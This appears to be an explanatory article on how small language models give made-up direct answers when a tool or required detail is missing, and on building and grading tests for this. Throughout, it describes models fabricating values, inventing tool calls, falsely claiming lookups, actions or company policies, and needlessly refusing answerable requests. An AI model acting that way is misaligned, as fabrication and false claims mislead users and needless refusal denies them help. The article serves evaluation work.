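# Hallucinated direct answers in small language models when a tool or a needed detail is missing

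## What a hallucinated direct answer is

A language model writes a reply using the text it receives (the prompt) and what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, or numerical weights. Neither source normally contains tomorrow's weather or a customer's bank balance. Developers therefore connect models to tools, which are software such as a weather service or a database query, so that the model can request a lookup before it replies. The right lookup is impossible if the developer has supplied no suitable tool (a missing-tool case) or the user has left out a detail that the tool needs (a missing-detail case). The model should then say so or ask for the missing detail. If it instead makes up the information and states it as fact, the reply is a hallucinated direct answer.

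### The tool-calling loop

Suppose a developer builds an assistant with one tool, `get_weather(city, date)`, which returns the forecast for one city on one day and requires both values. A user asks whether it will rain in Lisbon on 14 March. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides what follows into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's request along with a tool specification: the tool's name, a description of what it does, and its parameters.
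2. The model outputs a tool call. This is a piece of structured text, usually in the data notation JSON, that names `get_weather` and gives "Lisbon" and "14 March" as the arguments.
3. The application reads the call and runs the code behind `get_weather`.
4. The application sends the result, say 15 degrees and an 80% chance of rain, back to the model together with everything that came before.
5. The model writes the final reply: rain is likely, so take an umbrella.

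The model only outputs text and runs nothing itself, and at step 2 it can output a made-up forecast as easily as a tool call. The specification is also text. According to OpenAI, the software inserts it into the system message, the block of instructions before the user's request, in a syntax the model has seen in training. If the application finds no tool call in the output, it normally passes the text to the user.

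That surrounding software can also cause made-up answers, so a hallucination rate describes the model and the software together. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 runs of proprietary models that contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written both a request for an action and a final answer in a single output. The software accepted the final answer and stopped before running the action, so the answer stated a result the model had only predicted. The interface also affected a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, which issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with its native function-calling format.

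### Why small models depend on tools

Researchers have no single definition of a small language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines one as a model that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, and adds that most models under 10 billion parameters qualified in 2025. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses only the parameter count, with the same limit of 10 billion. The count has become the safer choice because devices have changed. According to a staff reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, the iPhone 17 Pro runs a model with 20 billion parameters under iOS 27, while the iPhone 16 runs one with 3 billion, and the two models call tools differently.

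A model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. *KARLA* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that puts the limit at about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model can hold about 750 megabytes of facts and a 70-billion-parameter model about 17.5 gigabytes. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) concludes that a small model holds only a fraction of a large one's world knowledge, whatever its training data. Apple tells developers that its 3-billion-parameter model is "not designed for world knowledge or advanced reasoning."

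*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) tested models of many sizes and found that the large ones scored roughly twice as high as the small ones on recalling facts from training, while linguistic skill depended less on size. A small model can therefore phrase a forecast convincingly while having far less knowledge to draw on.

Outside information makes up for some of the gap. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared three sizes of the open model nanochat and found that adding relevant text to the prompt multiplied accuracy on one set of questions by 2.4 for the smallest model and by 1.9 for the largest. Although small models need this help more, they do not always gain more from it. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which covered models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieved text raised the probability assigned to the correct answer more for the smaller models, but it raised multiple-choice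 accuracy more for the larger ones.

All of this concerns stable facts. For live readings and private records, size makes no difference, because the information changes after training and a tool is the only way to get it, as Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. For example, a larger model is no better at predicting from its training alone whether it will rain in Lisbon on 14 March. A small model needs tools for that kind of question and also for many ordinary facts. It also often runs on a phone or an embedded device where, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note, nobody may be checking its output.

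### What the model should do

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a test of tool-calling decisions, sorts a model's possible responses into four types: a direct answer in text, a tool call, a follow-up question, and a statement that the model cannot answer (usually called abstention). Each type is correct for some requests to the weather assistant.

When the user names Lisbon and 14 March, the model should output the tool call. When the user asks only "Will it rain on 14 March?" and the city appears nowhere in the prompt, the model should ask which city the user means. If the user mentioned three messages ago that she lives in Lisbon, or if the application has added the phone's location, the prompt already contains the city and the model should use it.

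Suppose the user now asks for today's pollen count in Lisbon. `get_weather` returns no pollen data, whatever arguments it is given. The model should abstain, for example by saying, "I can't look up pollen counts, but I can check the forecast."

A direct answer is right when the user asks which country Lisbon is in, because the model needs no tool to answer. *Tool use with Claude*, part of Anthropic's model documentation, describes the same boundary: Claude responds directly for stable knowledge, creative tasks and conversation, and calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the prompt.

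### What can go wrong

The model might answer the question with no city by saying that 14 March will be mild with light rain in the afternoon. It might answer the pollen question with "moderate, about 40 grains per cubic metre." Both are hallucinated direct answers. They read exactly like the replies a user would get after a successful lookup, and there is no tool call to inspect.

A model can also skip the call and make up a forecast when the tool and both details are present. This fits the definition too, but the right response here is a tool call, whereas in the other two cases it is a follow-up question or an abstention. Anyone measuring the behaviour should therefore count this case separately.

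Other wrong responses do include a tool call. For the pollen question, the model might output an invented tool call such as `get_pollen(city="Lisbon")`, which uses a tool that is not in the prompt. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses the term "tool hallucination" both for this error and for misusing a listed but irrelevant tool, such as calling `get_weather` to find out about pollen. An application cannot run a tool that does not exist, so an invented tool call usually produces an error.

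An invented argument is harder to notice. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and Claude may fill in "New York, NY". The tool then runs normally and returns a real forecast for a city the user never mentioned. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to ask for the missing value, and less capable models are less reliable at this.

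Errors in the opposite direction also matter. A model asks a needless follow-up question when the user supplies Lisbon and 14 March and it asks which city she means, or whether she wants Celsius or Fahrenheit although the tool has no such parameter. It abstains needlessly when it declines a request that `get_weather` could have handled. A model that always did one or the other would never hallucinate a forecast but would be useless, so a test also needs requests that the tools can handle.

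Some made-up replies claim an action rather than give information. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of labelled hallucinations, has a category named Missing Tool for replies that claim an action or capability no available tool can supply. The category includes fabricated live prices as well as false claims to have booked a table or sent a message. The weather assistant would be making the second kind of claim if it replied "I've set a rain alert for you" without a tool for setting alerts. Strictly, this is not a direct answer, since the user asked for an action, but it would still mislead her.

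### Unsupported answers and wrong answers

Whether a direct answer counts as hallucinated depends on where the information could have come from. If the user asks which country Lisbon is in and the model replies "Spain," that is an ordinary factual error, because the training data contained the right answer many times and a better model would give it. A made-up forecast for a particular day next spring is hallucinated, because no amount of training could supply the real one.

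A lucky guess is therefore still unsupported. Suppose a model says it will rain in Lisbon on 14 March without looking anything up, and it does rain. If it rains there on one March day in three, a model that always predicts rain for March days will be right a third of the time, but the user can't tell which predictions will be right. So a grader should check whether the model had any basis for the forecast, not whether it rained.

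Some cases are harder to classify. A reply that March in Lisbon is usually mild with some rain is legitimate general knowledge, provided the model presents it as such and makes clear that it has no forecast. The same words presented as the forecast for the 14th are a hallucination. Obscure but stable facts, such as the population of a village, are harder still, because a large model may have stored the figure while a small one has not. Whether a question counts as one the model "could not have answered from its training" therefore depends on the model.

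Ross and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping only questions that require a tool, so every direct answer in their test is a hallucination. They acknowledge that this leaves out tasks such as arithmetic, which a small model on a phone can attempt unaided or pass to a calculator, which is more accurate but slower.

A related failure can occur after the model calls a tool. Sethi and colleagues forced the model to call a tool, then had the tool return something unusable, such as a corrupted account balance. Under a typical deployment prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash either stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining in 14.1% of responses. When the tool returned an explicit error, the rate was zero. These responses are not direct answers, because the model had called a tool. The contrast is still suggestive for the missing-tool case, where the model gets no error message about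 the absence of a pollen tool.

### ToolBench and the Berkeley leaderboard

Much of the later testing builds on two collections. The first is ToolBench, which Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) assembled for *ToolLLM* from 16,464 real web interfaces in 49 categories, including sports, finance and weather. (Xu and colleagues released an unrelated and much smaller dataset under the same name that year.) Qin's team sampled a few interfaces at a time and had ChatGPT write requests that those interfaces could serve. They told ChatGPT to include every required parameter and to invent specifics, such as an exact road name instead of "an address."

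This procedure almost rules out a missing tool or a missing detail. Qin and colleagues did not set out to write unsolvable requests, although under their grading rules a refusal of such a request passed and a made-up answer failed. ToolBench was typical in this respect. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* that most earlier work assumed that all the necessary tools and information were available. They made their own test partly by altering ToolBench requests so that a necessary tool or piece of information was missing.

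The second collection is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, a public ranking that has become the standard test of tool calling. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that its main method checks the structure of each tool call without running the tool. This lets the test cover thousands of functions. BFCL also has an "irrelevance" category, in which none of the listed functions fits the request and the model should not call any. Patil and colleagues reported that even the best models of the time had weaknesses, including in deciding when not to act.

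A model passes an item in this category if it doesn't call a function. In presenting its own BFCL scores, the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model may either say that no function applies or respond without one. For the pollen question, an abstention and "about 40 grains per cubic metre" would both pass. Some direct answers in the category are fine, though. One item asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, and offers only a function that computes body mass index. A model that replies "25 square metres" has answered correctly.

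Version 3 of BFCL has 17 task types, two of which are longer conversations with a missing function or a missing parameter. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the documentation of a software library for running such tests, the grading of these conversations checks the state of the simulated system and the calls the model made, but not what the model told the user. Ross and colleagues find the same limitation in ToolSandbox, a conversational test from 2024. According to Sethi and colleagues, tests that grade only the final answer give the same score to a fabricated value and a truthful report of failure, since neither gives the user the correct value. A model could thus do well on the irrelevance category while inventing an answer to every question in it that needed a tool.

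## Building questions that cannot be answered without the missing tool or detail

Each item in a tool-calling test pairs a user's request with a list of tool specifications. To count hallucinated direct answers, a tester needs items that a model could answer directly only by making something up. The tester usually starts with requests that a tool can serve, discards those a model could answer unaided, removes the tool or a needed detail from the rest, and checks the resulting items by hand. The test also needs control questions that the model should not decline.

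### Filtering out questions a model could answer unaided

For When2Call, Ross and colleagues took requests from version 2 of BFCL, which they chose because people had written them. They then had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, sort each request into one of five classes according to what an answer would require:

- **Public data:** facts found in books or internet datasets, such as the specific heat capacity of water.
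- **Calculator:** arithmetic and formulas, such as the hypotenuse of a triangle.
- **Specialised tool:** statistical, musical or machine-learning software, for example to generate a melody in C major.
- **Real-time information:** weather, share prices or a shop's opening hours.
- **Database:** private or public records, such as all lawsuits in New York State between 2010 and 2012.

A model with enough knowledge could in principle answer questions in the first two classes, so the test excludes them. Of its 3,652 items, 2,178 need real-time information, 534 need a database and 940 need something else, such as population-modelling software.

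The specialised-tool class is the weakest of the three remaining classes because a model can answer some of its questions without a tool. One example in the sorting prompt asks for a chi-squared test on a table of four small numbers. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic and gives about 0.08, so a direct answer could be correct. A language model can also write out a melody in C major. A tester who wants every direct answer to count as a hallucination should probably keep only the real-time and database classes.

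Even those two need care. The sorting prompt treats the driving time from Boston to New York as real-time information, but "about four hours" is a fair answer from general knowledge. Adding "if I leave at five this afternoon" would make the question depend on live traffic. The database class includes sports statistics, but some models may remember a famous player's figures from training. Private records, such as a customer's orders, are safer.

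*The Reasoning Trap* used human annotators to remove requests that a model could answer, even partly, from common facts or general advice. Its test set, SimpleToolHalluBench, began with 349 tools from an earlier safety test, and ChatGPT-4o wrote requests for them. Two annotators reviewed every request, and a third settled disagreements. The removals left 296 tools.

### Listing no tools

The simplest way to create a missing-tool case is to list no tools, which removes the risk that a listed tool turns out to be useful. When2Call has 258 such items. SimpleToolHalluBench has 296, in which the system message contains only the statement that the model is a helpful assistant.

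The wording of the request also affects what a question tests. In SimpleToolHalluBench's no-tool task, the user names the missing tool, for example by asking the model to use `get_restaurant_address`. This implies that the tool exists, so the question partly tests whether the model will contradict the user. In the second task, which lists one distractor tool, the user describes the information she wants, such as a current occupancy rate, without naming a tool. This is closer to ordinary use, because users of a finished product seldom know what its functions are called.

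The two tasks therefore differ in their wording and system messages as well as their tool lists. The distractor task's system message adds long instructions on how to call functions and format the final answer. A higher hallucination rate on one task doesn't show that the distractor caused it. To measure the effect of a distractor, a tester should send the same request with and without it and keep the rest of the prompt as similar as possible.

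### Swapping the tool for its nearest neighbour

Yang and colleagues kept the user's request and replaced the tool it needed with a similar one. They joined each tool's name and description into a single text and passed it through a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They compared two vectors *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity:

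cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. They replaced each removed tool with one of the tools with the highest values. In one item, the user asks for the price of a share on 15 March 2022. The replacement for `QueryStock` is `QueryBalance`, which returns the user's account balance.

They applied this to two collections, ToolBench and API-Bank. ToolBench supplied 477 of the finished items, each with one user message and an average of about five tools. The other 423 came from API-Bank, a set of conversations written around 73 tools, and each has about six turns and two tools.

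The closer the replacement tool is to the original, the more likely it is to do the same job, which is a problem for this method. In one failed swap, a user wanted unique identifiers for the entries in a database, and the search replaced one identifier generator with another. In another, the user wanted synonyms for "plethora", and the search replaced a dictionary with a search engine, which could presumably find some. The conversation also still contained the dictionary's reply to an earlier question, which already listed "glut" and "myriad" as synonyms. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole prompt as well as the tool list.

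### Writing a related question

Another option is to keep the tool and change the question. Ross and colleagues gave Mixtral a tool specification and asked for one specific question, of 10 to 30 words, that the tool could not answer. They wanted questions on a related subject because the mismatches in BFCL's irrelevance category are often easy for a model to spot. In their example, the model has a tool for looking up student records and the user asks for grades. The pollen question for the weather assistant is similar.

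Ross and colleagues applied the five-class filter only to the original request, not to the newly written question. The model may still be able to answer a question from training even when no listed tool can answer it, so the tester should run the filter again on the new questions.

### Deleting a required detail

For missing-detail cases, the tool stays but the request omits a value the tool requires. Ross and colleagues used a program to pick one required parameter from the tool specification. Mixtral then rewrote the request without that parameter's value, keeping all the others and avoiding stand-ins such as "a specific location." Because the program had already chosen the parameter, Mixtral didn't have to interpret the specification, and the questions improved considerably.

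For its missing-detail questions, When2Call uses only tools with at least two required parameters. If a share-price tool has only one parameter, deleting it leaves "What is the current stock price?", which is too vague to be a realistic request. `get_weather(city, date)` has two, so deleting the city still leaves a realistic question, "Will it rain on 14 March?" This restriction explains why When2Call has 1,062 missing-detail items but 1,295 of each of its other two types.

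Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose what to remove, with five worked examples as a guide. This produces more varied gaps, including requests that become entirely unclear, but gives the tester less control. In one item, the user wants to validate a tax number and look up a country's tax rates, and GPT-4 removed both the number and the country. A model's reply could then ask for one detail and leave out the other, which makes it harder to grade.

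The detail must also be absent from the rest of the prompt. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) includes a prompt for writing requests with a missing detail. It instructs the writing model to change almost nothing except the missing value and not to ask for anything that earlier tool results already contain.

### Continuing the conversation

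The same prompt also produces a suitable follow-up question and the user's answer, using the value from the original tool call. This scripted answer allows the test to continue after the model's question. BFCL's longer conversations similarly withhold a function when the user first needs it and restore it on the next turn, as *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes.

A second turn that supplies the missing tool or detail shows whether the model can finish the task, but it can distract from the first reply, where a hallucinated direct answer would appear. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) quotes a statement that BFCL used to check that the model produced no output while the function or detail was missing, but now checks whether the model performs correctly once the missing information arrives. A tester counting hallucinated direct answers needs to save and grade the first reply separately.

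The tester should also disable a withheld tool in the software, not just delete it from the prompt. In one case from *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, the model xLAM-2-8b called a withheld `place_order` function to buy shares, then called it again when the function returned. This placed a duplicate order, so the simulated system had evidently run the first call.

### Checking the items

Automatic changes fail often enough that someone has to read the results. The three test sets differ in how much of this their makers did:

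| Test set | Missing-tool items | Missing-detail items | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call (Ross and colleagues) | 1,295 | 1,062 | Sample of 50 per type |
| Yang and colleagues | 900 | 710 | Every item, by two authors |
| SimpleToolHalluBench (*The Reasoning Trap*) | 592 | None | Every request, by two annotators and a third for disagreements |

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) presents another test set, with 1,749 examples and 906 tools, that covers both under-specified requests and unavailable tools.

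Yang and colleagues rejected a swap if any listed tool could still serve the request. They rejected a removal if the lost information was not essential, if the remaining requests in the message were still achievable, or if the conversation no longer read naturally. They started with 450 requests from API-Bank and 764 from ToolBench. Assuming they tried a swap on every request, about 94% of the API-Bank swaps passed, but only 62% of the ToolBench swaps did. A likely reason is that ToolBench has longer tool lists, so one of the remaining tools can sometimes serve the request.

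Some questions are faulty because a vague answer is partly right. Ross and colleagues cite a request for a specific forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park. A model that replies that the trees will grow a moderate amount has not given the forecast, but has said nothing clearly false. The researchers trace the problem partly to BFCL's unusually specialised tools, which a user needs only if she wants an answer in exactly the form they provide. Asking for a dated reading or a figure from a named account leaves less room for vague replies.

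They also found that Mixtral very occasionally wrote a question that could be answered with the listed tool. The best response is then a tool call, so a test that expects an abstention will mark a correct model wrong.

When2Call gives two figures for the quality of its questions, 92% in the main text and 82% in the appendix. The appendix lists nine faults among 100 questions, which would make 91%. But all nine are among the 50 missing-tool questions, which the model should decline. Nine out of 50 is 18%, so the 82% seems to describe those questions alone. The reviewers found no faults in the 50 missing-detail questions.

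The relevant figure for measuring answers to missing-tool cases is 82%, but it comes from a small sample, so the true share of faulty questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. A model could partly answer three of the nine faulty questions without a tool, which could inflate the hallucination rate. The other six used vague terms or referred to something the user had never mentioned, so a follow-up question would be a reasonable reply even though the answer key expects an abstention.

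It also helps to have people who did not write the items check some of them. Yang and colleagues asked nine people whether the tools and details were sufficient in 180 API-Bank items, a balanced mix of altered and unaltered ones. Their answers matched the intended ones 81% of the time. Some of the mismatches were probably human error, but others may point to ambiguous items, which a tester can find by looking at where people disagree with the answer key.

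### How the distractor affects the failure

The choice of distractor tool affects which kind of failure a test finds. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models often call an irrelevant tool when the details in the request fit its parameters, which they named structural alignment bias. In their example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only listed tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. The tool requires a game title and a region, and the request supplies both, so the model can make a valid call even though the tool checks the wrong store.

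To separate a tool's relevance from the fit of its parameters, they built families of tools with identical parameters but different subjects. They took tools from BFCL and another test, ACEBench, and replaced each tool's subject with alternatives that could not substitute for one another, such as different game platforms. GPT-4o wrote five requests for each tool, each with a value for every parameter. They then paired the requests with other tools from the same family. With 101 families, 10 pairings per family and five requests per pairing, this produced 5,050 items in which any tool call is an error.

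The five models tested had between 4 and 14 billion parameters. When the distractor was a randomly chosen tool, each model made wrong calls in at most 0.16% of items. When it came from the same family, the rate was 10.5% for Watt-Tool-8B and between 34% and 42% for the other four. Adding parameters to the tools and matching details to the requests raised the rate further, to 90.4% for Qwen3-14B with four extra tool parameters.

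Next, they edited the tools to test whether the fit itself was responsible. On a version of the test with one extra parameter, Qwen3-8B made wrong calls in 53.4% of items. Replacing one parameter with another that the request did not supply reduced this to 23.2%, and removing a parameter reduced it to 26.1%. Adding a parameter for which the user had given no value reduced it only to 46.2%. In missing-detail cases the tool also has a parameter with no value, so this last result suggests that the model will often make a call anyway, probably with an invented argument.

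Similar wording does not explain the bias. Liu, Lin and colleagues moved values from the request into the tools' descriptions and deleted the corresponding parameters, so the tools' text resembled the request more closely but the tools had fewer parameters to fill. Wrong calls became less common, falling from 83.1% to 57.1% for Qwen3-8B when four parameters were moved. The nearest-neighbour method of Yang and colleagues does not control for parameters, because it compares only names and descriptions. For example, `QueryStock` needs a share code and a date, whereas its replacement, `QueryBalance`, needs only a token identifying the user. The two are close in meaning, but the details in the request don't fit the replacement.

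Larger models did not reliably do better. On the version with one extra parameter, the rate was 60.4% for Qwen3-4B and 62.2% for Qwen3-32B. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before replying reduced its rate from 47.2% to 30.8% on a smaller sample. Liu, Lin and colleagues traced the bias to two competing sets of attention links, the connections through which a model passes information between parts of its text. One set responds to whether the tool suits the user's goal and makes a call less likely, while the other responds to matches between details and parameters and makes a call more likely. When the models made a wrong call, the first set had a weaker effect than usual and the second a stronger one.

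For the weather assistant, the request for today's pollen count in Lisbon fits `get_weather(city, date)` perfectly, so a test full of such items may record many misused tools. A tool that computes body mass index has no place for a city or a date. With that as the distractor, the model will probably reply in text, and the reply may be either an abstention or a hallucinated direct answer. (Liu, Lin and colleagues measured only whether a model began a tool call, so their results do not show how the text replies divided between the two.)

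Wrong calls can hide a model's tendency to make up answers. If a model responds to 40% of the items with only a wrong call, it can give direct answers to at most 60%. A low direct-answer rate on a test with well-fitting distractors may therefore mean only that the model fails in another way. A tester can check this by running the same requests with no tools, with a poorly fitting distractor and with a well-fitting one, and reporting the direct-answer rate for each.

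### Control questions

Every test set needs some requests that the listed tools can serve, to catch a model that declines everything. The unaltered original requests suit this purpose well because they differ from the test items only in the tester's change. When2Call includes 1,295 of them, and Yang and colleagues also use their originals this way.

Scoring each original together with its altered version makes the control stricter. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 such pairs, in which the versions differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the simulated environment. Missing parameters and insufficient tools are two of its eight types of change. A model gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the original and declines or asks on the altered version, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A model that ignores the content and acts at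 random with probability *p* gets both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

The controls also need checking, because a request that the tools should be able to serve may fail for an unrelated reason. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the expected tool calls for the first version of every pair and discarded any pair whose calls failed. Three annotators then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed.

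For missing-detail cases, a useful extra control is to put the deleted detail elsewhere in the prompt, such as in an earlier message. A model that has only learned to ask for a city whenever the latest message lacks one will fail this control, because it will ask for a city that the prompt already contains.

The other essential control is a question that needs no tool, asked while tools are listed. When2Call has no such questions, because a direct answer is never correct in it. A developer who relied on that test alone could end up with a model that refuses to answer simple questions, such as which country Lisbon is in, and the score would not reveal the problem. The questions discarded by the five-class filter can serve as controls, particularly those in the public-data class. Another source is the collection that Wu and colleagues (2026) published with *To Call or Not to Call*, a study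 of when a model needs web search or a calculator. One of its questions asks who painted *L'empire des lumières* (René Magritte), which many models can answer from training. Before using a question as a control for a small model, the tester should ask it several times with no tools listed and keep it only if the model reliably answers correctly.

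## Recording and labelling what the model does

The tester runs the model on each test item and sorts the replies into categories. This requires the text of each reply and the trace, a log of everything the model produced and every tool call that the software ran. For example, the reply "It will be 15 degrees with light rain" is correct if `get_weather` returned those values, but hallucinated if the model never called the tool.

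Human graders can't make up for a missing trace. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, three annotators judged agents' replies against short descriptions of the tasks, while a program checked the same replies against the trace. The program and the majority of the annotators disagreed on 18 of 85 replies. In eight of those 18, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result, which the annotators accepted.

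For each item, the tester should save the full prompt, the raw output before any parsing, the calls the software ran and their results, the text the user would see, and whether the model stopped on its own or hit a length limit. Checking only the final answer makes a model look better than it is. In the same study, a check of the answer alone passed 49.4% of 1,040 replies, while a check of the whole trace passed 41.5%.

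### The order of the checks

The tester can label each first reply in three steps:

1. Look in the trace for a tool call that the software ran. If there is one, label the reply as a tool call, and note whether it used a distractor tool or an invented argument.
2. If no call ran, look in the raw output for a failed attempt, such as malformed JSON, a call to a tool that is not in the prompt, or an output that stops partway. Label it as a broken call, an invented tool call or an incomplete output, unless the text also states the requested information.
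3. Sort the remaining replies by their text. A reply that gives the requested information is a direct answer, including any that step 2 passed on. One that only asks for a missing detail is a follow-up question, and one that only declines is an abstention.

On missing-tool and missing-detail items, every direct answer then counts as hallucinated, but not on control questions that need no tool.

Some published tests stop after the first step. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) labels any reply without a valid executed call "Tool-Skip". An abstention, a malformed call and an invented share price would all get that label. The label works for Soni's test, where the right tool is always available when the model needs one, but it can't measure hallucinated direct answers when the tool is missing.

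The program in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* applies its labels in an order close to the one above. If a reply states values although no tool call ran, the program labels it as fabricated before considering whether it was a refusal or a failed call.

When a control request does need a tool, the tester has to decide whether the model made the right call. Requiring every argument to match exactly can be too strict. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, this rule accepted only 600 of 1,011 calls to the expected tool. A tester should read some of the rejected calls before treating them as errors.

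### Calls that the software cannot read

The second step matters most for very small models. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, tested five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 100 requests, with two methods of choosing each next word. Every request named the right tool and listed every argument, so the model only had to write the call in JSON. Five of the 1,000 replies were valid JSON as written.

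Shahriar and Mastoi used a recovery program that removed code-formatting marks, took everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, and tried to read the result as JSON. With this program, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 75 of 100 calls right when it always chose the most probable next word. The program could not read any of the other 25, which included all 20 weather requests. Shahriar and Mastoi attributed the weather failures to formatting because the model could generally copy the values.

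Across all five models, unreadable output caused roughly nine failures in ten. The published tally is 588 of 658 failures, although the results for the individual models total 688 of 732. A grader that treats every reply without a readable tool call as a direct answer would count many of these failures as hallucinations.

A recovery program can also make the opposite mistake. If a model declines a request and shows a sample call to explain what it would need, the program may extract the sample and report it as a real call.

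A parser that misreads tool calls can make a model appear to abstain correctly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran four models on BFCL's irrelevance category, in which a model passes by not calling a function. One of them, a reasoning model, wrote its calls in its own format, but the parser was built for plain JSON. It misread the calls, and the model was scored as correctly abstaining on 97.5% of the items. The best of the other three models, Qwen3-8B, scored 91.5%, so the error would have put the reasoning model first.

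Verma excluded the result. The fault is clear from the same model's other scores, as the parser found a valid format in only 20.5% of the model's outputs, compared with 84.5% to 100% for the other models. A tester can check for this by giving the model requests that the tools can serve and running its outputs through the same parser. If the parser finds few valid calls, the model's abstention scores mean little.

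Empty and unfinished outputs need their own label too. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) classifies errors from the raw output before parsing. It reports that small Qwen2.5 models often produce empty outputs when the system message is long, and attributes this to length limits and the template that formats the prompt.

Reasoning models have a similar problem, because they can reach the output limit before they begin the answer. Verma gave Qwen3-8B a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) on mathematics questions with its reasoning switched on. On average, the model used all 256 on reasoning and had none left for the answer. An output like this is not an abstention, and the tester should rerun the item with a higher limit.

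### When the software disables the tools

The surrounding software can also prevent a model from calling tools at all. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe choosing models at the chip maker Infineon for a service that extracts values from component datasheets. The model had tools for opening and searching each datasheet, and an accuracy check compared its answer with the value printed there. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, passed the check on every question without opening any datasheets.

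The cause was a setting that required the answer in a fixed JSON format. With Anthropic's models, the requirement applied only to the final message. The software running Qwen applied it from the first token, blocking every token that did not fit the format, including the one that begins a tool call. Qwen could only fill in the JSON, so it supplied the values along with made-up quotations from the datasheets.

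The accuracy check missed the problem because the values were right. They may have come from training or from the prompt, which a later code review found had been leaking the graded answers. Ye and Lin discovered the missing calls when someone read a trace. They fixed the fault by removing the setting and having the model submit its answer through a tool call.

Qwen3.5-27B is not a small model, but the fault was in the software that ran it and could affect a model of any size. Such a fault can also return after an update. A later update to the same software made a newer Qwen model repeat a tool-call token until it reached the length limit whenever the answer format was long, and each request still returned a success code.

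Ye and Lin wrote two rules to catch such cases. One flags an accurate answer if the model made no call to navigate the datasheet, and the other flags it if the model never used the search or table tools that would let it check the value. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 ordinary extractions and caught all 50 planted faults. But Ye and Lin planted those faults by withholding the tools whose use the rules check for, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules catch other faults. The rules would also miss a model that reads the wrong document.

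These rules would be useless in a missing-tool test, because a correct reply makes no calls either. A setting that disabled tools might even improve the results by preventing invented tool calls. Only the control requests would reveal the setting, because the model would fail to call a tool there.

### Mixed replies and lucky guesses

Many replies combine two types of response. The simplest rule is that a reply is a direct answer if it gives the user the requested information, whatever else it contains. The user who asked for today's pollen count in Lisbon might get any of these replies:

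| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| "I can't look up pollen counts, but today's is about 40 grains per cubic metre." | Hallucinated direct answer |
| "It's probably moderate today, though I can't be certain." | Hallucinated direct answer, with a disclaimer |
| "I can't look up pollen counts. They are usually highest in spring." | Abstention |
| "I can't look up pollen counts. Would you like the weather forecast?" | Abstention |
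| "With a pollen tool, I could call `get_pollen(city="Lisbon")`." | Abstention, if no call ran |
| "With a pollen tool, I could call `get_pollen(city="Lisbon")`. The count today is moderate." | Hallucinated direct answer |

The guess with a disclaimer is the most debatable case. It is less misleading than a confident figure, but it still gives the user a baseless value for today. Recording the disclaimer separately lets the tester report the results with and without such replies. The remark about spring is general knowledge and makes no claim about today.

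The same rule applies when a detail is missing. If the user asks whether it will rain on 14 March and the model replies, "Which city are you in? If it's Lisbon, expect rain," the reply counts as a direct answer even though it also asks a question.

A reply that declines and then asks a question is harder to label. Ross and colleagues found that some of the abstentions Mixtral wrote for When2Call also contained a follow-up question. When the tool is missing, the label should be abstention if the reply makes clear that the model can't get the information. If the model only asks, "Which part of Lisbon?", the label should be follow-up question. That reply is wrong because no answer from the user would help, but the model has not yet made anything up.

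The tester can also mark, separately from the main label, any offer the model can't fulfil. `get_weather` can supply the forecast offered in the table, but a model that offered to set a pollen alert would be claiming an ability it lacks. The tester can also mark false excuses separately, such as a made-up company policy against sharing pollen data. Sethi and colleagues count invented policies and capability limits as dishonest even when the model has declined to give a value.

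An unsupported claim gets the same label whether it is right or wrong. Lucky guesses can be common, and in one experiment in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), 11 of 21 unsupported claims happened to be correct.

### Claims of a lookup that never happened

Sometimes the answer also includes a false claim that the model looked the information up, such as "According to the latest pollen data." The main label is still "hallucinated direct answer", but it is useful to mark the false claim separately because that claim gives the user a specific reason to trust the answer.

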